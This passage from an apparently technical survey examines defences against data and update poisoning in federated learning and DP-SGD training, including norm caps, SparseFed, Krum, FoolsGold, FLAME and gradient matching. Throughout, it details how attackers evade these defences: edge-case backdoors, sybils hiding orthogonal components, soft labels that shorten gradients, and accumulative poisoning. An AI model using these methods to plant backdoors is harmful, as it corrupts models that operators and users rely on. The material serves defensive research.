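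The theorem's second bound, which matters more for norm caps, shows that Δ has to be longer the closer the edge-case inputs are to ordinary ones. Suppose that the second coordinate of every ordinary input to a layer is 0. Changing the second parameter then has no effect on ordinary data. To shift the output by 1, the attacker has to change that parameter by 0.5 for the input (1, 2), but by 10 for the input (1, 0.1). A tighter cap therefore gives the attacker more reason to choose unusual inputs.

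The paper also gives two worst-case results on detecting backdoors. The first is that deciding whether a network agrees with the correct labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The second is an argument that a backdoor can sit in so small a region of the input space that gradient-based methods will almost certainly miss it. The proof sketch defines this region as the inputs whose average coordinate is at least a half, but that would cover half of all inputs under the uniform distribution it assumes. A threshold of three quarters would fix this. Neither result rules out finding the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

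The paper's projected attack works like Sun and colleagues' norm-bounded attack, but uses edge-case examples. The attacker's model must stay within a fixed distance of the server's current model. On CIFAR-10, the researchers set both that distance and the cap to 2. To get past Krum, they had to use a smaller distance, which they also reduced as training went on.

One attacker took part in every tenth round. Each round had 10 clients for images and tweets and 30 for digits. The researchers report that, with well-chosen distances, the projected attack got past every defence they tested, including norm clipping, Krum and MultiKrum. Krum sometimes helped the attack, for the reason Bagdasaryan and colleagues had given.

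The digit experiments allow a rough comparison with Sun and colleagues, though the networks and backdoors differed. Sun and colleagues stopped their attacker with a cap of 3, which left it a budget of 0.1 in every round. *Attack of the Tails* used a cap of 2 and an attacker who was present a tenth of the time, so the budget averaged about 0.007 per round. This attack succeeded with about a fifteenth of the budget, most likely because of the choice of inputs, since Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs the attacker targeted.

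An attacker who could only supply mislabelled data, and couldn't control the length of its update, also succeeded against norm clipping. The server shortened the attacker's updates, but the attacker took part repeatedly and the backdoor built up over a series of rounds. Krum stopped this weaker attack on both images and tweets, but MultiKrum stopped it only on images.

Krum blocked the backdoor, but it also excluded some honest clients. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. MultiKrum selected their updates only when several of these clients happened to be in the same round. In another test, an honest client held 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum again kept the backdoor out but excluded this client too, and the model did badly on WOW planes.

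### What a cap still prevents

None of this makes a norm cap useless. Panda and colleagues tested what happens without one, using a defence, SparseFed, that restricts the direction of the combined update:

1. The server clips each client's update and averages the results.
2. It adds the average to a running total of changes that it has not yet applied.
3. It applies only the k largest entries of that total and keeps the rest for later rounds.

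On CIFAR-10, k could be as low as 1,000 for a network with about 6.6 million parameters. The idea is that attackers usually need to change different parameters from the honest majority, and those parameters are rarely among the top k.

An experiment with SparseFed on CIFAR-10 had 10,000 clients, 100 of them malicious. The attackers tried to make the model mislabel a chosen set of images. The attack failed when the length of each update was capped at 3. Without a cap, the model mislabeled every image in the set. SparseFed changes only the k parameters with the largest update entries, so attackers who could scale up their update without limit could fill those k places and control the direction of the model's update as well as its size.

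A cap also improved rules designed to work without one. With the same numbers of clients and attackers, and no collusion, adding a cap cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 10.0% for Bulyan and from 100% to 71.6% for trimmed mean. Ordinary accuracy dropped by 1.3 points with Bulyan and 4.6 points with trimmed mean.

Used on its own, the cap gave results that depended heavily on its size. An average of one attacker in each round of 100 clients achieved the following against plain averaging with a cap:

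| Cap | Budget per round | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 13.6% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.4% | 69.1% |

Under a cap of 5, which looks like a good compromise here, the attack success rate was 100% when Panda and colleagues allowed an average of two attackers per round, who colluded by sending the same update. Two attackers with a cap of 5 have the same budget, 0.1, as one attacker with a cap of 10. The later attack was also better tuned, so the budget may not fully explain the result.

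Panda and colleagues also repeated Sun and colleagues' backdoor on a larger scale, with 35,000 clients, a much larger network and 3,000 images of 7s. About 3% of the clients were malicious, close to the original share. Clipping failed completely, which they take as a sign that the defence does not scale. But they set the cap at 5, which had already been too loose in the original experiments. A cap of 3 would have been a fairer test of scale.

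A fixed cap is also weak late in training. As the learning rate falls, honest updates shrink towards zero, but an attacker can still send a vector as long as the cap and outweigh them hundreds of times over. Panda and colleagues suggest lowering the cap in step with the learning rate. In one test this reduced the attack's success against both trimmed mean and Bulyan from 100% to about 81%.

SparseFed resisted the colluding attackers much better than clipping alone. Their success rate was 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and below 3% on Sun and colleagues' backdoor, though it was 23% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Restricting direction also reduced ordinary accuracy. The paper puts the loss at no more than 1%, but in its own CIFAR-10 comparison without attackers, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 79.8% with k = 1,000 and to 87.0% with k = 50,000. Clipping alone lowered it to 88.0%.

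### How many attackers are realistic

The budget fM/n grows in proportion to the attackers' share of the clients, so even a loose cap can be sufficient if that share is small enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues' case for simple caps therefore depends largely on limiting attackers to 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. Baruch and colleagues' attackers controlled 5% to 24% of the workers, and those in SparseFed's main tests controlled 1% to 3%.

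The argument for such low limits is mainly about cost. To send arbitrary updates, an attacker has to break into devices, or buy them at about $25 each and modify them. The attacker then has to avoid antivirus and anti-abuse systems, and may have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a larger share of devices, but could probably take over the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

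Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator can prevent mass fake accounts. If an attacker could run millions of them, they say, the operator should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning. In groups of up to 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, a single malicious member is at least 1% of the clients, but they argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make update poisoning unlikely.

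The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because the price of controlling a given share of devices depends on the size of the deployment. For an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 each. That would deter most criminals but not a government. They also include deployments with only a few thousand clients in the same category, and in a deployment that small, a single phone is more than 0.01% of the total.

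The cap made the attacks negligible, but their results without a defence show that even these shares can do harm. With 0.01% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. They call this highly robust, which is fair compared with earlier claims that one attacker could stop training, but few operators would accept a loss of 10 points.

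Those attacks all aimed to lower overall accuracy, so honest clients' updates counteracted them in every round. Updates of the same total size could have more effect if they were used for an edge-case backdoor. If attackers make up 0.1% of clients and the cap is 3, they can contribute an average of 0.003 per round, or 15 over the 5,000 rounds of Shejwalkar and colleagues' longest test. If they make up 0.01%, they can contribute 1.5. Whether that is enough to plant a backdoor depends on how much of it honest training reverses.

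Two results suggest that attacks on chosen inputs can work at these shares, at least when there is no cap. *Attack of the Tails* varied how often its attacker took part, down to one round in 100, which is 0.1% of all updates with 10 clients per round. The backdoor still took hold gradually if training lasted long enough, apparently without any defence in place. Panda and colleagues attacked an undefended model with 10 malicious clients out of 10,000, also 0.1%, and changed the labels of about 487 of 500 chosen images. Ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, which an operator might notice. When they targeted only 50 images, they changed the labels of all of them and accuracy stayed at 88%.

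Not all later benchmarks have adopted the smaller shares. BackFed, the 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, let attackers control 10% of the clients, a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning. Much smaller shares are hard to test in small simulations. *Attack of the Tails* used 200 clients on CIFAR-10, so its smallest share of attackers, 0.5%, was one client. A direct test of the dispute would need tens of thousands of simulated clients, an edge-case backdoor, a cap that honest updates rarely exceed and no more than one attacker per thousand clients.

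## Clipping the gradients of poisoned data, 2019–2021

A company that trains a model on collected data can clip each example's gradient separately. The attacker in this setting supplies only data, not updates. Clipping worked fairly well against a single poisoned example, but much less well against groups of examples whose gradients point in the same direction.

### DP-SGD

Most of the tests used DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016 to protect the privacy of training data. It is designed to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one example hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. Each training step works as follows:

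1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a norm cap C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to every entry of the sum. These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary gradient step.

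For example, suppose C is 1 and the batch contains two gradients, (3, 4) and (0.6, 0). Clipping turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.6, 0) unchanged, so the sum is (1.2, 0.8). With σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each entry of the sum by about 0.5.

Limiting what a model can learn from any one example also limits what it can learn from a poisoned one. The privacy guarantee can provide a proof of this, but only with enough noise. Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD as a practical defence without relying on the guarantee, often with too little noise for meaningful privacy.

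### How poisoned gradients differ

Before testing any defence, Hong and colleagues measured how the gradients of poisoned examples differ from those of clean ones. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and made two kinds of poisoned examples.

One kind of poisoned data contradicted what the model learns from clean data. The researchers laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress and labelled the result "dress". The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine similarity between the two was negative. The difference in length was greater when the researchers retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because its clean gradients had become small. As the coat became more visible, the cosine similarity moved towards −1.

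The other kind was a backdoor. They put a white square in the corner of some pictures, labelled them all "coat" and retrained a network on the clean data plus these pictures, which made up 1% of the total. The poisoned gradients again stood out in the early passes over the data, but by the end both the ratio of lengths and the cosine had fallen towards zero. By then the network had learned the trigger, which conflicted little with its earlier training.

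Hong and colleagues concluded that poisoned gradients are larger than clean ones and point in different directions, and that a general defence should reduce both differences before the gradients update the model. They call this gradient shaping. Unlike most earlier defences, it doesn't try to find and delete the poisoned examples, which is hard when they look like clean ones.

The evidence that all poisoning attacks share these two properties is weaker than the paper suggests. A table lists the expected effects of ten earlier attacks on gradients, but most entries are inferences from the Fashion-MNIST experiments. The measured lengths may also be ambiguous, because the researchers averaged the poisoned gradients and the clean gradients over each pass. If they averaged the vectors before taking the norm, as their description suggests, a high ratio could mean that each poisoned gradient is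 long, or only that the poisoned gradients point in more similar directions than the clean ones do.

DP-SGD also meets only half of the definition, because it limits each gradient's length but never compares its direction with another's. Any effect it has on direction comes from the random noise it adds and from clipping, which changes how much each example contributes relative to the others.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

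Hong and colleagues measured damage by the relative accuracy drop, the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. They trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats and added 40% as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones.

When the poisoned examples were ordinary pictures with flipped labels, the relative drop in accuracy was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with each gradient clipped at 4.0. Caps of 1.0 and 0.1 did no better than 4.0, and adding noise made the result worse. Because the attack was weak even without a defence, clipping improved accuracy by less than two percentage points.

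An attack by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang did far more damage. Caps of 4.0 and 8.0 gave no improvement, and a cap of 2.0 increased the relative drop from 0.178 to 0.217. The attack's 4,320 poisoned examples consisted of 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat and 350 copies of two pictures of dresses. The classifier learned these three pictures first, reaching over 90% accuracy on the poison while still below 80% on the clean data.

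Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would catch it. It is still informative because identical examples have identical gradients, which add up without cancelling.

### How clipping can turn a total

The earlier example with gradients of 4, −1 and −1 showed that clipping each gradient can reverse their average. This can work in an attacker's favour. Suppose a batch contains ten examples and the parameters can move only left or right:

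| Examples | Gradient of each | Total before clipping | Total after clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean, not yet learned | 5 to the right | +15 | +3 |
| 3 clean, already learned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 poisoned | 1 to the left | −4 | −4 |
| All ten | | +11 | −1 |

The clean examples easily outweigh the poisoned ones before clipping, but clipping reverses this, even though the poisoned examples are a minority of the batch and have the shortest nonzero gradients. Any cap below 4/3 has the same effect here.

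Clipping in effect weights each example, giving the least weight to those with the longest gradients. When these are clean examples that the model currently gets wrong, as here, clipping suppresses the gradients that would correct it. If the cap is low enough to shorten all gradients except those close to zero, the clipped examples all have the same influence, however wrong the model is about them. Examples the model has already learned still have little influence because their gradients are close to zero.

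The Steinhardt result plausibly arose because the model fitted the repeated pictures quickly and was left with errors on clean examples. The cap would then have shortened the gradients of those clean examples. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Under a cap of 4.0, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradients fell from 2.53 to 2.22 for the flipped labels but rose from 2.50 to 3.65 for the Steinhardt attack.

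### One poisoned example, then several

Clipping did better against attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen test example, the target. The attacker took a correctly labelled example from the class it wanted the model to predict and altered it slightly, so that the model represented it internally much like the target. Hong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the target after any pass of retraining, without losing more than 5% of its accuracy.

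On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records divided into 100 types of customer, a single poisoned record succeeded against 46.58% of targets. A cap of 0.1 cut this to 9.33%, with a relative accuracy drop of less than 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, a cap of 1.0 held the attack's success rate to 1.33%, with a drop of 0.04. On CIFAR-10, a cap of 0.1 cut the success rate from 50% to 21% but also reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half. A setting with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave the same protection on CIFAR-10 with a drop of 0.15, which is still large for stopping a little over half of the attacks.

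Some of DP-SGD's protection lasted through later training without it. The attack succeeded 16.67% of the time against a Purchase-100 model trained with DP-SGD and then retrained normally on poisoned data, about the same as against an ordinary model retrained with DP-SGD (17.81%). A developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune might therefore make it somewhat harder to poison by training it with DP-SGD, though the experiment used only a small linear model.

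The defence mostly failed once the attacker could add more records. On Purchase-100, at least 94.67% of these attacks succeeded at every cap tested. Lowering the cap from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned records needed from 1.08 to only 5.43, about 0.05% of the 10,000 in the training set. Five examples that push in the same direction can contribute five times as much as one, as with colluding clients under a norm cap.

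Noise stopped most of these attacks but reduced the model's accuracy too much to be practical. With a cap of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack success rate fell to 7.14%, successful attacks needed 27.5 records on average, and the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

### Why noise doesn't steer

Because the noise is independent of the examples, it adds random variation to the sum of the gradients without removing any component the poisoned gradients share. Over many steps, that shared component grows faster than the random variation. This counts against Hong and colleagues' suggestion that noise works by preventing the gradients of several poisoned examples from pointing in a similar direction.

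Suppose the cap and the noise multiplier are both 1, and every batch contains one poisoned example whose clipped gradient has length 1 and always points the same way. Over 400 steps, the poison contributes 400 in that direction. The noise adds a random amount of typical size 1 along the same direction at each step, but these amounts partly cancel, so their total is typically √400 = 20, one twentieth of the poison's contribution.

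The noise also affects every other direction. In a model with a million parameters, the noise added at each step has a length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000, which is a thousand times the length of the poisoned gradient. All of this noise disturbs the rest of what the model is learning, though most of it has no effect on the backdoor. This is why a defence based on noise tends to reduce accuracy so much.

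If poisoned examples appear only occasionally, noise can hide one of them but not a coordinated group. In the Purchase-100 tests, retraining consisted of 50 passes over 10,000 records in batches of 100, or 5,000 steps. A single poisoned record appears in 50 of those steps, so under the same cap and multiplier it contributes at most 50, compared with about 71 for the noise. Five poisoned records contribute up to 250. This calculation ignores the clean gradients, which may counteract the poison, so an attacker would probably need more records than it suggests.

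Hong and colleagues proposed reducing the noise as gradients shrink during training, because a fixed amount increasingly obscures the signal from the clean data. This would give up the privacy guarantee, and they left the idea for future work.

### Gradient matching

The attacks in those tests produced aligned gradients only as a side effect. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that aims for alignment directly. It too targets a single image, such as a photograph of an otter that the attacker wants the model to classify as a Labrador. The victim trains a new network from scratch, so the attacker can't know its starting parameters or the order of the training images.

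The simplest way to do this would be to add the otter picture to the training set with the label "Labrador". Training would then lower the attacker's loss, which measures how far the model is from calling the otter a Labrador. But a person checking the data might notice the wrong label, so the attacker instead looks for small changes to correctly labelled pictures of Labradors that make their gradients resemble that of the mislabelled otter.

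Gradients change greatly in length over the course of training, so the attack matches only their direction. Let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss and p the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images. The attacker minimises

1 − cos(a, p)

using a network already trained on clean data, whose parameters stay fixed. Starting from random changes to the chosen images, it adjusts the pixels over 250 steps, always keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. At each step it also shifts, crops or flips the images at random, because the victim is likely to do the same in training. It repeats the whole process eight times and keeps the version with the best alignment.

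Geiping and colleagues prove that alignment is enough, under certain conditions. Let g be the victim's training gradient, η its learning rate and K a bound on how quickly a can change as the parameters move. A training step lowers the attacker's loss if

ηK‖g‖ < ‖a‖ cos(a, g)

Their proof uses this condition, but the statement of the theorem inverts the ratio of the two norms. If the cosine also stays above some positive number for the rest of training, the model approaches a point where a is zero and the attacker's loss is locally flat. They can't guarantee that the cosine stays positive, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the parameters. In their measurements, the cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after an early phase of training on clean data.

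Clipping a batch gradient is a poor defence because it shortens g without changing the cosine. Any step that met the condition before clipping still meets it afterwards, though it may reduce the attacker's loss by less.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1% of the training images by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time against a standard 18-layer network. The representation-matching attack that Hong and colleagues had tested against succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same framework. Accuracy on other images changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images gave an 80% success rate.

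Geiping and colleagues tested whether direction matters more than length. When they had the attacker match the whole gradient, including its length, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. For very narrow networks, however, matching the whole gradient worked better. Each experiment used only ten randomly chosen pairs of target and class, so small differences in success rate mean little.

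The attacker must alter a good share of the data for each target. Altering 4% of the images to attack 16 unrelated targets at once caused only 18% of the targets to be misclassified. The attack also transfers unevenly between kinds of network. In a separate benchmark with smaller changes to the images, poison made with one kind of network succeeded 45% of the time against the same kind but 8% against an older design. Making the poison with several kinds of network at once raised the success rate against the older design to 35%.

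Geiping and colleagues then tested a defence based on DP-SGD. To push the attack's success rate below 15%, the defender had to add so much noise that the model lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. An attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the attack's strength by applying similar noise and clipping while making the poison.

The test gives little evidence about per-example clipping, though. To save computation, the researchers clipped only the average gradient of each batch, at a fixed cap of 1, and varied only the noise. Clipping each example's gradient could have changed the balance between clean and poisoned images, for better or worse. An attacker could presumably respond by aligning the sum of the clipped gradients instead, but the researchers didn't test either possibility.

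### Poison with shorter gradients

An attacker can also avoid a cap by making poisoned gradients short. In *HaS-Nets*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) did this by changing the labels of backdoored images. An ordinary label gives one class all the probability, but their attacker gives the target class, say, 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 equally among the remaining classes. The model still learns to choose the target class when the trigger is present, because every other class has a much lower probability in the label.

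The effect on the gradient is easiest to see at the start of training, when a network that distinguishes ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1. With the usual loss function, the gradient with respect to the network's outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the label:

| Label for the target class | Entry for the target class | Each of the other nine entries | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
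| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.033 | 0.32 |

Every entry is a third as large, so the gradient is a third as long and points in the same direction, as if the attacker had clipped it. A cap that would have shortened the original gradient may not shorten this one, and the model has more time to learn the poisoned data.

Ali and colleagues tested the attack against gradient shaping on Fashion-MNIST, with 600 poisoned images, a gradient cap of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01. On a simple network, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 10–20% of the time and the version with softer labels succeeded 63% of the time, though the rate varied a lot between passes over the data.

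On a convolutional network, a type better suited to images, the ordinary labels instead worked better for the attacker. Ali and colleagues explain that noise more easily drowned out the shorter gradients. Strong noise, with a multiplier of 1.0, stopped the attack when 1% of the data was poisoned, but with 3% poisoned, the success rate was 85.9%. Tripling the number of examples that pushed in the same direction overcame the noise, as the calculation above would suggest.

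The attack also depends on the trainer accepting labels with fractional probabilities, but many datasets allow only one class per image. The attacker could instead submit several copies of an image with different labels. Their average gradient would be the same, but each copy would have a full-length gradient for the trainer to clip.

HaS-Nets, the defence that Ali and colleagues proposed, is closer to a check on direction. The trainer keeps a small set of trusted data, 2–15% of the size of the training set. After each pass over the untrusted data, it trains briefly on the trusted set, measures how the loss on each untrusted example changes, and leaves out examples whose loss rises too much. To first order, training on the trusted data raises an example's loss when that example's gradient has a negative inner product with the trusted gradient, so the trusted gradient serves as a reference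 direction. In their tests, the defence cut attack success rates from over 90% to below 15%.

### Damage that builds up before it shows

In all of these attacks, the attacker prepares the poison before training starts. But some services update their models continually on new data, so an attacker can adapt each batch to the model's current state. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used such batches to prepare a model over many steps so that a single later step would ruin it.

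Let v be the gradient of the loss on held-out data and t the gradient on a later batch, called the trigger batch. To first order, a training step on the trigger batch with learning rate η changes the held-out loss by −η(v · t). On a normal model, v and t point in roughly the same direction, so the loss falls. The attacker nudges the parameters towards a region where v · t is strongly negative, while keeping the model's accuracy roughly constant so that nobody monitoring it notices. Training on the trigger batch then sharply raises the held-out loss, even if the batch contains only clean data.

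They tested clipping in a simulation of federated learning where the attacker altered gradients directly. After 40 passes of clean training on CIFAR-10, the model was 83.4% accurate. The table shows accuracy after the trigger step for the strongest version of two attacks. The direct attack used one very harmful batch. The accumulative attack prepared the model over 1,000 steps and then used a clean batch.

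| Cap | Direct attack | Accumulative attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 21.2% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 76.6% |

Clipping at 1 made the direct attack harmless, because that attack relied on one very long gradient. The accumulative attack used many gradients of acceptable length that pushed towards the same goal, but a tight cap still greatly reduced the damage. The accumulative figures also include any accuracy the model lost before the trigger step, so the sudden drop may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Pang and colleagues found that a tight cap also slowed ordinary training.

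The attack was much weaker when the attacker could change only images. When the attacker altered every image during the preparation phase, the largest drop at the trigger step was about 12 percentage points. When the attacker altered 10% of each batch, the largest drop was about 6 points. In both settings the attacker could see the model's parameters at every step, which is realistic for a federated client but less so for someone who uploads pictures to a company's website.

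### Rare examples and the choice of cap

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) makes the trade-off in choosing a cap more precise, using linear regression on data in which a few extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The trainer scales down large per-example quantities to a threshold τ, much as clipping scales down gradients. The attacker knows τ and makes its poison larger when τ is larger.

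A low threshold discards signal from the rare clean examples, and a high one lets in more poison. Suppose the chance that an example exceeds size s falls as 1/s². Leaving out constants, the error from lost signal is then about 1/τ, and the error from poison is about ετ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. The two are equal when

τ = 1/√ε

With 1% of the data poisoned, the best threshold is about 10 and each error is about 0.1. With 4% poisoned, the best threshold falls to 5 and each error doubles to 0.2. The best threshold therefore depends on how much of the data is poisoned, which a defender usually doesn't know.

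The model's excess loss grows with the square of these errors, so it is proportional to ε. Halder and colleagues show that in smooth models without such extreme examples, excess loss is normally proportional to ε², so a small amount of poison does far less harm. If data is limited relative to the number of parameters, the loss in their example grows even faster, in proportion to √ε, so cutting the poison to a quarter would only halve the damage. These results concern overall accuracy in a simplified model and do not test DP-SGD, but they suggest that clipping does the most harm where rare examples matter most.

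In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) finds a similar tension in a defence that penalises large input gradients during training. These gradients measure how the loss changes with an input's pixels rather than the model's parameters. The penalty weakened backdoors, but it also provably reduced the model's ability to fit its data.

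## Comparing updates by cosine and sign, 2018–2023

A server judges an update's direction by comparing it with a reference. Some of the first direction checks compared clients' updates with one another, while others compared them with the current model or with an update the server had computed from its own clean data. The reference largely determines which attackers a check can catch and which honest clients it will penalise. All of these checks read individual updates, so a server that uses secure aggregation needs extra cryptography to run them.

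### Clients that agree too closely

Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) assumes instead that honest updates should differ, because honest clients hold different data, while sybils (fake clients run by one attacker) all push towards the same goal. An attacker who can open accounts freely can outnumber the honest clients, and then any rule that follows the majority fails.

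Their defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients that resemble one another. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine between every pair of totals. Let vᵢ be client i's highest cosine with any other client.
3. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, it multiplies the cosine that counts against client i by vᵢ/vⱼ. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
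4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining cosine, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, multiplies each client's new update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose two sybils have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and an honest client has a cosine of 0.3 with one of them. Step 3 reduces the honest client's cosine to 0.3 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.1, so its weight is 0.9 and each sybil's is 0.1. Rescaling turns these weights into 1 and 0.11. With the setting Fung and colleagues used, the last step turns any weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1, so the sybils lose all their influence.

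In a demonstration without the FoolsGold defence, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and two sybils sent updates trained on 1s labelled as 7s. The model misclassified 96.2% of 1s as 7s. With FoolsGold, even 990 sybils failed against ten honest clients. In further tests on digits and faces, five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time, whether the honest clients held separate classes or random samples from all classes.

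FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious client, because there was no second attacker sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest running it with MultiKrum. In one single-attacker test on network traffic, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client for apparently colluding with the attacker.

"Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning" uses cosine because an attacker can easily change an update's length but, the paper argues, can't change its direction without weakening the attack. That isn't quite true for a group of attackers. Two sybils that both want to send a vector a can instead send a + z and a − z, where z has the same length as a and is at right angles to it. If a = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), they send (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0 but still add up to 2a.

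Fung and colleagues tested this trick on handwritten digits, and it worked when the server compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared fewer than 10% of them, chosen for their influence on the output, because the attackers had hidden z in parameters that mattered to neither task. When the server compared only 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked like colluders. An attacker can also track its sybils' similarity and send poison only when it is low. With a very low threshold, this took at least ten sybils for every honest client whose data opposed the attack. That requirement is substantial, but FoolsGold assumes that attackers can create sybils easily.

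FoolsGold needs a history of each client's updates, which limits where a server can use it. In a large phone deployment, each client takes part too rarely to build one up. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server has to store every client's total.

### Filtering by cluster

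*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) again treats agreement as a sign of honesty, but combines the direction check with clipping and noise. The server computes the cosine between every pair of clients, uses these values to find a cluster containing more than half of the clients, and discards the rest. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm of all the updates in the round, averages them and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median.

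The median cap shrinks as honest updates shrink, so it doesn't become too loose late in training, as a fixed cap does. If most clients are honest, the median cap also can't exceed the longest honest update.

The paper's text describes cosines between clients' updates, but its printed algorithm computes them between the clients' complete models. *FLAIRS* (2023), a hardware implementation, uses the updates. The difference matters because a model's parameter vector is usually much longer than one round's update. If the current model is (100, 0) and two clients send the opposite updates (0, 1) and (0, −1), the cosine between the updates is −1, but the cosine between the resulting models, (100, 1) and (100, −1), is 0.9998. The clustering algorithm adapts to the scale of the differences, so it may still separate the two. But comparing whole models makes the check depend on an update's length, which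 contradicts the paper's claim that scaling an update up doesn't affect the check.

FLAME performed well against published attacks. When malicious clients trained their backdoored models to stay close to honest ones, FLAME cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to zero without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. It cut the success rate of an edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%, though accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

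In the same comparison, FoolsGold stopped the backdoor on Reddit posts but let it through 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on network traffic. Nguyen and colleagues explain that FoolsGold works when clients' data differ strongly, as Reddit users' posts do. Fung and colleagues had not found this weakness in their tests on clients with similar data, so the result may also depend on the attack.

One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tests FLAME's direction filter separately from the rest of the defense. They gave each of 80 malicious clients, out of 200 clients in total, a different share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%, so that no gap separated the malicious models from the honest ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. By the paper's definitions of its detection rates, the filter accepted all 80 malicious clients and rejected about 80 of the 120 honest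 ones. Full FLAME reduced the attack's success to zero, although its filter caught barely more attackers, so clipping and noise provided nearly all of the protection against this adaptive attack.

The filter was more useful against attackers who didn't adapt. On the same network-traffic data, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, removing the backdoor completely with noise alone required so much noise that ordinary accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

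### Adding distances to cosine

Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* that any single measure is easy to evade. Their server calculates three numbers for each client: the Euclidean norm of its update, the Manhattan norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values) and the cosine between the client's model and the model it started from. It measures how far each number lies from the other clients' numbers and combines these distances into one score, allowing for their different scales and correlations. It then discards the fixed share of clients whose scores are most unusual.

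An update's Euclidean and Manhattan norms together give some information about its direction. The updates (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have Euclidean norm 5, but their Manhattan norms are 5 and 7. The ratio of the Manhattan norm to the Euclidean norm doesn't change when an attacker rescales an update. It is low when a few parameters account for most of the change and high when the change is spread evenly.

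On CIFAR-10, against an edge-case backdoor whose updates stayed within a set length, the combinations gave these results:

| Measures used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 55.1% |
| Cosine | 66.8% |
| Euclidean norm | 54.1% |
| Manhattan norm | 64.8% |
| Both norms | 67.4% |
| Cosine and Manhattan norm | 6.6% |
| All three | 3.1% |

Cosine alone was worse than no defence, presumably because it removed more honest clients than malicious ones. FLAME held the same attack to 5.1% but lost about six points of ordinary accuracy, which Huang and colleagues blame on its noise. Their own method lost almost no accuracy. They didn't test an attacker who matched all three numbers to those of honest clients. Such an attacker would still have a lot of freedom in choosing an update, because three numbers barely constrain a vector with millions of entries.

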